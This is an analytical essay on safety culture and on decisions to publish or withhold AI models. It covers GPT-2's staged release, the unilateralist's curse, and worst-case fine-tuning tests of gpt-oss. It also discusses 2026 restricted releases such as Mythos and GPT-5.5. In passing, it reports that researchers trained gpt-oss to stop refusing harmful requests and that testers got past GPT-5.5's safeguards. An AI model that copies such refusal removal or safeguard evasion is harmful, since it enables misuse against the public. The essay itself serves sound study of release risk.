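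Researchers at Berkeley were more hopeful than Perrow. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that had run for years with very few serious accidents, and called them high reliability organizations. According to the summary in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), such organizations tend to treat small irregularities as problems to investigate, value maintenance as much as new features, have people check one another's work, and look for faults in the system before blaming individuals.

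It's hard to say how much these habits contribute to the good records. The researchers picked the organizations because they were safe, so an organization with the same habits and a serious accident would not have entered the sample. The US nuclear arsenal had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but the political scientist Scott Sagan later examined its history and found a long series of near misses. The habits may also work less well at AI companies. A carrier crew launches and lands aircraft thousands of times and can learn from small mistakes. An AI company changes its product every few months and cannot practice with a real leak, though it could practice with dummy files.

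### Haste and layered checks

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Challenger and Sverdlovsk as disasters that happened without much competitive pressure, but both organizations were in a hurry. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how repeated launch delays had reversed the burden of proof, so that the engineers had to show the launch was unsafe. Earlier flights had come back with damaged seals, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

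Alibek describes the Sverdlovsk plant as the busiest of its kind, with three shifts working around the clock and a supervisor eager to get home. His account is secondhand, but it fits a pattern in state-run industry. Kroll and colleagues recount that the operators at Chernobyl, another of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, ran the fatal test late at night because the plant first had to supply power to factories trying to meet their quarterly quotas.

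Hendrycks and colleagues are right that an accident doesn't require a commercial rival. But we can't use their cases to estimate how often organizations fail when nobody is rushing them, because quotas and launch dates can push people to cut corners just as a competitor can. If AI companies agreed to slow down but managers kept setting the same tight deadlines, the agreement would prevent fewer accidents than one might hope.

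Haste is especially damaging to layered safeguards because it can weaken all of them at once. To take invented figures, four independent checks that each miss 10% of errors together let through only one in 10,000. But if the company rushes 1% of its releases and skips all four checks on them, about one error in 100 gets through, nearly all of them in the rushed releases. Improving every check to miss only 5% of errors would barely change the total, whereas halving the number of rushed releases would cut it almost in half.

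The lesson is to make checks hard to skip, using the kind of automatic block that would probably have stopped the release of WizardLM-2. Barkett and colleagues also recommend giving the power to stop a release to people who don't answer to the managers responsible for shipping it. The example also shows why it is wrong to multiply the benefits of precautions together, as the estimate of a 33-billion-year wait requires.

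### Evidence that safety culture works

Neither of the 2026 papers measures whether a better safety culture prevents accidents at AI companies. Barkett and colleagues compare AI developers with the organizations behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and find the same commercial pressure, misplaced confidence after past success, poor internal communication and weak outside oversight. Because they chose three disasters to study, they cannot say how often organizations with these problems avoid one. They also concede that "consistency is not proof", since departing safety researchers and revised safety policies might also be signs of a company learning. They propose a test, which nobody has yet run, of whether companies' policies change after new safety findings, as they should if companies are learning, or loosen after competitors' moves, as they should if standards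 are drifting.

Kroll and colleagues also argue mainly from parallels, and they warn against treating culture as something a company can install like software. They do cite some experiments on group decisions, in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was an act. A company that assigns someone to object to every release may also see little effect, especially if the objector cannot delay a release.

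The US Navy provides better evidence. It lost 16 submarines to accidents between 1915 and 1963, then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict program for certifying that hulls and related systems are sound. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, after cutting safety work from the submarine's overhaul to return it to service sooner. The improvement is large, but submarine technology also advanced over those decades, and the cause of the Scorpion's loss remains disputed. SUBSAFE also relies heavily on inspections and written records, so its success supports the case for enforceable rules as much as the case for shared attitudes.

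In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world adopted a safety checklist. But in 2014, Urbach and colleagues found that deaths hardly changed after Ontario required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. Ontario's death rate was already lower, and some staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. An AI company that adopts publication review because a regulator demands it could also see little benefit.

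## Decisions to publish, delay or withhold

Reviewers who check research before publication usually have to judge its dangers before anyone has been hurt. Clearing something harmful results in an accidental release, but withholding it gives the organization another secret to guard. OpenAI was unusually open about one such decision in 2019, when it delayed the release of GPT-2.

### GPT-2's staged release

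GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications*, published on February 14, 2019, OpenAI said it would withhold the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, along with the training code and data. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model, so it hoped mainly to gain time for discussion.

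Over the next nine months OpenAI published four versions, from the smallest to the largest.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility to readers, out of 10 | OpenAI's main reasons for releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested | Much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | Useful applications and no misuse found |
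| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Barely more convincing than the August version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

The credibility scores come from surveys by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) included the results when it was published with the last version of GPT-2. For each model, 200 people read a news story that GPT-2 had made up and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The difference between the two largest models was small enough to be due to chance. Many readers noticed errors and explained them away. All the stories continued the same sentence about a seized North Korean cargo ship, so the scores might differ for other subjects. OpenAI reported that in an earlier survey, using good samples picked by a person, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles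 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

Software could often recognize GPT-2's writing, but not reliably enough to screen the internet for it. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time on the full model's writing. If one article in 100 were machine-written and the detector were wrong 5% of the time on both human and machine writing, it would correctly flag 95 out of 10,000 articles and wrongly flag 495. About five out of six flagged articles would therefore be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. Fine-tuning made detection harder. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing, including jihadist and white supremacist texts. The resulting models wrote fairly consistent propaganda, most of which an existing detector classified as human-written.

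OpenAI also monitored online forums where people had previously organized disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building a tool to do it, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the interest to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning had probably created a small attention hazard. They admit that they could not observe skilled groups such as state agencies, and they knew several governments had experimented with the model.

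### Whether the delay worked

Many specialists thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers, some of whom saw no motive for withholding the model except publicity. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had let journalists but not independent researchers try the full model, and had listed possible harms without rigorously assessing any of them.

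By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. They adapted the public code of Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers had built to study fake news. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing.

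Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 hindered work on countermeasures, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own text. OpenAI's results only partly support this. OpenAI based its best detector on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it outperformed a detector of similar size based on GPT-2. Training the detector required samples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI had published in May, but did not require the full model's weights.

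OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, gave a different defense of the delay in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He expected AI researchers to need precedents for handling risky work, and since none existed, OpenAI was creating one. By November, larger language models were already public, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give others a complete test case. The idea spread a little. Grover's makers and the companies Hugging Face and AI21 also held back their larger models for a time.

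OpenAI saw no serious misuse of GPT-2, but that doesn't show that the delay worked. The delay may have given people time to prepare, GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or the misuse may have gone undetected. Nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019. The final three months of delay are easier to judge, and they can't have prevented much, because readers found the full model barely more convincing than the August version and anyone who wanted a model of that size could download the students' copy.

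### When several groups hold the same finding

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking with other researchers. His decision did little to limit access, because the Brown students released theirs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes situations like this, in which several well-meaning groups can each take a step that affects everyone. If each group relies on its own judgment, the step happens more often than it should, because only the most optimistic group needs to act.

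If ten groups make the same dangerous discovery, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten relied on the same test and so made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 5%. Real groups read the same papers and use similar tests, so the true figure is probably between the two.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which a group gives weight to what the others think before acting alone. The principle can block useful work. If all ten groups had to agree before anyone published, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe finding dangerous, they would suppress about 40% of safe findings. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. *Rational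 unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is not inevitable, since a group that knows its own judgment is fallible can act more cautiously. The Brown students who published a replica of GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the full model overrode OpenAI's restraint, but they may well have been right to publish.

Publication review can reduce the risk within each group. If every group in the example added a second reviewer who made independent mistakes at the same rate, each group would wrongly publish 0.25% of the time, and the chance that any did would fall from 40% to about 2.5%. Reviewers who share an employer and the same test results will reduce the risk less.

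OpenAI's agreements with outside researchers studying GPT-2 required them to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds. Salesforce tried a review process based on work by the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group, before it published its own language model in 2019. It is unknown how often such reviews stop a dangerous paper. They also leave developers to judge their own work, and EFF doubted that any single organization could do this objectively. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access to a model. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported unflattering results.

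Early access can lead to a leak, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that the risk grows with the number of partners. Weights can leak even when a developer keeps them on its own machines and offers the model as a service. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). LLaMA's weights leaked about as quickly the following year.

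### Help for attackers and defenders

A dangerous finding may still be worth publishing if it helps defenders more than attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what this depends on. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to apply a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. A research idea therefore helps fairly capable attackers, while code helps less skilled ones and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication, if a good defense exists, and if they can put it in place cheaply.

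Flaws in software usually meet these conditions, because a company can often write a repair within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Much misuse of AI looks similarly hard to fix. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

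OpenAI compared its handling of GPT-2 to "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that no software maker could fix society's vulnerability to fake news. It argued that waiting would not by itself make anyone safer, and that powerful institutions would reproduce the model in the meantime.

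Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse for publishing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, all of them will publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

Their conclusion covers only misuse, and secrecy has other drawbacks. Open research speeds up science, spreads its benefits and lets outsiders see what AI companies are doing. EFF worried that withholding would become normal at the few companies rich enough to train large models, leaving everyone else to take their safety claims on trust. Secrecy can also weaken security by keeping warnings from people who need them.

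### Two experiments with dangerous results

Researchers can sometimes publish a warning without the details someone would need to cause the harm. The team whose drug-design system proposed some 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022 withheld operational details, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a system, not how poisonous its suggestions were. Withholding the details makes sense in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, because regulators and other chemists could act on the warning without a list of candidate weapons. But the warning also spread the idea that such systems could be misused. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* notes that anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge can now use machine learning in chemistry. Withholding the details probably did little to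 stop experts and mainly hindered people who could follow instructions but not work them out.

OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. Developers had usually tested whether an open-weight model refused dangerous requests, although anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead made the model as dangerous as they could and then tested it. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

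They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises. The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3, a closed model OpenAI already sold, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and beat the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 by three to five points. The hacking version hardly improved. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

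OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it would add little to what attackers could already do. Wallace and colleagues tested the model after training it to be more dangerous, which supports the decision better than a test of refusals would have. Their experiment may still underestimate the danger, because the training data were limited, the tools were simple, and most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. It may also overstate how much gpt-oss adds, because they did not give rival open models the same training, and those models may have been closer to gpt-oss than the scores suggest.

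Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with comparing each release only with the models already available. If ten releases in a row each beat the previous best by three points, each looks harmless, but together they raise the level by 30 points. Developers would therefore also need a fixed limit that no open release may cross. Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in outline and kept the altered weights private, although, judging by their results, a thief would have gained little from the weights.

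### The restricted releases of 2026

By 2026 developers were making these decisions about much more capable models. In the spring Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organizations because of the model's hacking abilities. Soon afterwards OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which was almost as good at hacking. OpenAI relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users and gave vetted users more freedom.

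This time outsiders had measured the danger. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. In 2019 OpenAI knew that readers found GPT-2's articles credible, but could only guess whether anyone would do much harm with them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still suggested that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were "fear-based marketing", and critics had said much the same about GPT-2. Anthropic may well have profited from the attention, but the test results make it hard to dismiss the danger as invented.

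The institute also found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to trust the company's assurance that the fix worked. Anthropic's restriction had weaknesses too. Transformer cited a leak involving Mythos that week as evidence that the company could not guard such capabilities well enough.

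Delay makes more sense for Mythos than it did for GPT-2. Software companies with early access can find and fix flaws in their own products, as responsible disclosure intends. But defenders without access don't get this help. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly lacked access to Mythos, and central banks outside the United States worried about being left behind. The delay may also gain little time. By early July, the Chinese security company 360 said it had built a tool with equivalent hacking abilities. Each company's restraint achieves less if a competitor releases a similar model, as in the unilateralist's curse.

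The US government has since become involved in release decisions. On June 9 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its latest model with safeguards, and limited Mythos, the version without them, to trusted organizations. Three days later the government barred non-US citizens from using either, reportedly because Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 search for software flaws. Anthropic could not tell which users were US citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after Anthropic improved the safeguards, and the public regained access on July 1, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it did not want this to become standard practice.

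Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and bring it back because it had kept the weights, whereas OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss.

### Grading biological data by risk

Another approach is to restrict the data that makes a model dangerous. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting newly created biological data into five levels. The lowest would cover the vast majority of data and carry no restrictions. The highest would cover data that could teach a model how to make a virus with pandemic potential more contagious, more harmful or better at evading immunity. Researchers could analyze the most sensitive data on secure computers, but could not remove the data or the weights of models trained on it.

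There is some evidence that withholding data can limit a model's abilities, though anyone who obtains the data can restore some of them. When developers left certain virus data out of the training of two biological models, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Researchers then trained one of them further on the missing kind of data, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The tests measured predictions on a computer, not anyone's ability to make a dangerous virus.

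The grading system depends on guesses about which data matter. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of how viruses behave are especially useful to a model, but some models already predict well from genetic sequences alone, many of which are public. Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic, so Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting them for any germ causing a major outbreak.
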